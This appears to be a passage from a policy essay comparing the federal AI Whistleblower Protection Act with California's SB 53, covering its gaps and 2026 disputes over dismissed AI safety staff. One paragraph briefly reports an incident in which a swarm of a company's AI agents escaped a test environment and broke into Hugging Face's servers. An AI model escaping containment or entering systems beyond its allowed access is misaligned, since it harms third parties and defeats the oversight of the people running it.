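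### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, who had questioned OpenAI about its employee agreements in 2024, introduced the federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on May 15, 2025, with five cosponsors from both parties. The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It applies to almost any employer that pays such workers and sets no threshold for computing power or revenue. Of the four workers with the same evidence of a dangerous model, only the unpaid adviser would clearly be left out.

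| | SB 53, final text | AB 1405 | Federal bill, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers bound | Developers above 10^26 operations | Registered AI auditors | Almost any employer that pays the worker |
| Workers protected | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the safety duties | The auditor's breaches of AB 1405 | Security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, breaches of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger |
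| Outside recipients | Attorney General and federal authorities | Attorney General, Labor Commissioner and a state website | Regulators, law enforcement and Congress |

The bill lists security lapses separately and does not require that any theft or harm has occurred, so it would clearly cover the subject of Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo. Its test for other dangers also lacks SB 53's thresholds for casualties and damage. Sayidali and colleagues consider this broader approach better suited to the uncertainty about frontier AI. They are right about reports of danger, but SB 53 sets no such threshold for reports that a developer has broken one of its safety duties.

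A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could go to federal court for a jury trial if the Secretary didn't decide within 180 days. A worker who won would get reinstatement, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. SB 53's clause lists no damages.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but identify several gaps. The most serious gap comes from the words "failure to appropriately respond". A worker might have to prove both that a danger existed and that the company dealt with it badly, and the company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. The law protecting federal employees uses the same danger test but does not require them to prove the second point.

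The bill also covers violations of federal law but not state law. Breaking a published framework violates California's law, but no equivalent federal duty existed when Grassley wrote the bill. The engineer who reports half-finished biological weapons tests would therefore have to show a substantial and specific danger, which an unfinished test does not do by itself. On that point, SB 53 protects a covered employee better than the federal bill would.

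Gitau and colleagues add that the bill would not protect researchers at outside evaluation organizations from retaliation by the developer whose model they test, because they are neither employees nor contractors of that developer. They want the bill to cover anyone who has access to a company's systems under a written agreement. This would protect more people than any version of SB 53 did.

The bill has two further gaps relevant to OpenAI's old exit agreements. It provides for lost pay but does not mention equity, which OpenAI's departing staff stood to lose. It also prevents contracts from waiving a worker's rights, including through compulsory arbitration, but does not ban companies from including terms that discourage whistleblowing. A departing researcher who never consulted a lawyer might still believe those terms are binding. Gitau and colleagues recommend copying the Securities and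 Exchange Commission's rule, under which the wording of an agreement can itself be a violation.

The bill went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chair in support, according to the federal Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They credit the amendment with adding contractors, but the 2025 bill already covered independent contractors. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act also has whistleblower provisions.

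Other AI bills were moving slowly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the eleven bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor. That month, Senate Republicans blocked attempts to speed up two AI safety bills.

Federal policy could weaken the state protections. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. If a court struck down SB 53's safety duties but left its Labor Code chapter in force, covered employees could still report catastrophic dangers, but they would lose the right to report breaches of those duties, which are usually easier to prove.

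### Warnings and dismissals in 2026

Several public disputes show that many of AI workers' complaints fall outside SB 53's clause. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Harm to children from an ordinary product would rarely meet the definition of a catastrophic risk. To be protected, she would have needed to report a breach of the safety duties, or of some other law under section 1102.5.

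In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote publicly that both companies were "gambling with our lives". This warning is too general to meet SB 53's danger test, and the clause does not protect public posts. Later that month, according to Lau and colleagues, The New York Times reported that OpenAI employees had warned that the company supervised its model tests poorly, and that executives had dismissed the warnings to avoid delaying releases. Those warnings come closer to what the clause covers. Whether the clause would protect the employees depends on what OpenAI's published framework promised about testing and on whether their jobs included managing the risk of incidents.

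The dispute that followed in October was about who had received information. OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reported that, according to the company, an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

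The researchers disagreed. Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In a letter to the company's safety oversight groups, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. The letter also said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

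Korbak said the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, the AI testing organization that Beth Barnes founded. OpenAI had itself brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which a swarm of the company's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further explanation. Since OpenAI did not specify which information the researchers had mishandled, outsiders cannot tell whether they broke a reasonable rule or the company used the rule as a pretext.

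Chan did not report any claim under SB 53, and both sides described the dispute in terms of company policy and safety culture. The dispute still shows the effect of the law's limits on who can receive a protected report. According to the California Legislature, a covered employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. This list does not include outside evaluators such as METR. The clause would therefore protect a safety researcher who took evidence of a catastrophic danger to the Attorney General, but not one who showed the same evidence to METR, even during an investigation that the company had requested.

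The "right to warn" signatories had asked for an independent organization among the recipients of employees' reports, but California never added one. One reason to leave out private evaluators is that SB 53 requires officials to consider trade secrets and security before they pass a report on, while an evaluator's duty of confidentiality would come mainly from its contract with the developer. Another is that the state would have to decide which organizations should receive reports. But a specialist evaluator can judge technical evidence that the Attorney General's staff might struggle with. SB 813 may eventually make the choice easier, because the state will have to select expert organizations for its own purposes, and a later legislature could let employees report to them.

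OpenAI's stated reason also matters because a company that accuses a whistleblower of mishandling sensitive information might try to use section 1102.5's trade-secret exception. SB 53's clause has no such exception, so the accusation would be a weaker defense against a covered employee who had gone to the Attorney General. A covered employee who had gone to an evaluator would find the accusation much harder to answer.

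Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argued that the dismissals showed AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. METR published a detailed report on the Hugging Face break-in in late August, but OpenAI had chosen to let it investigate.
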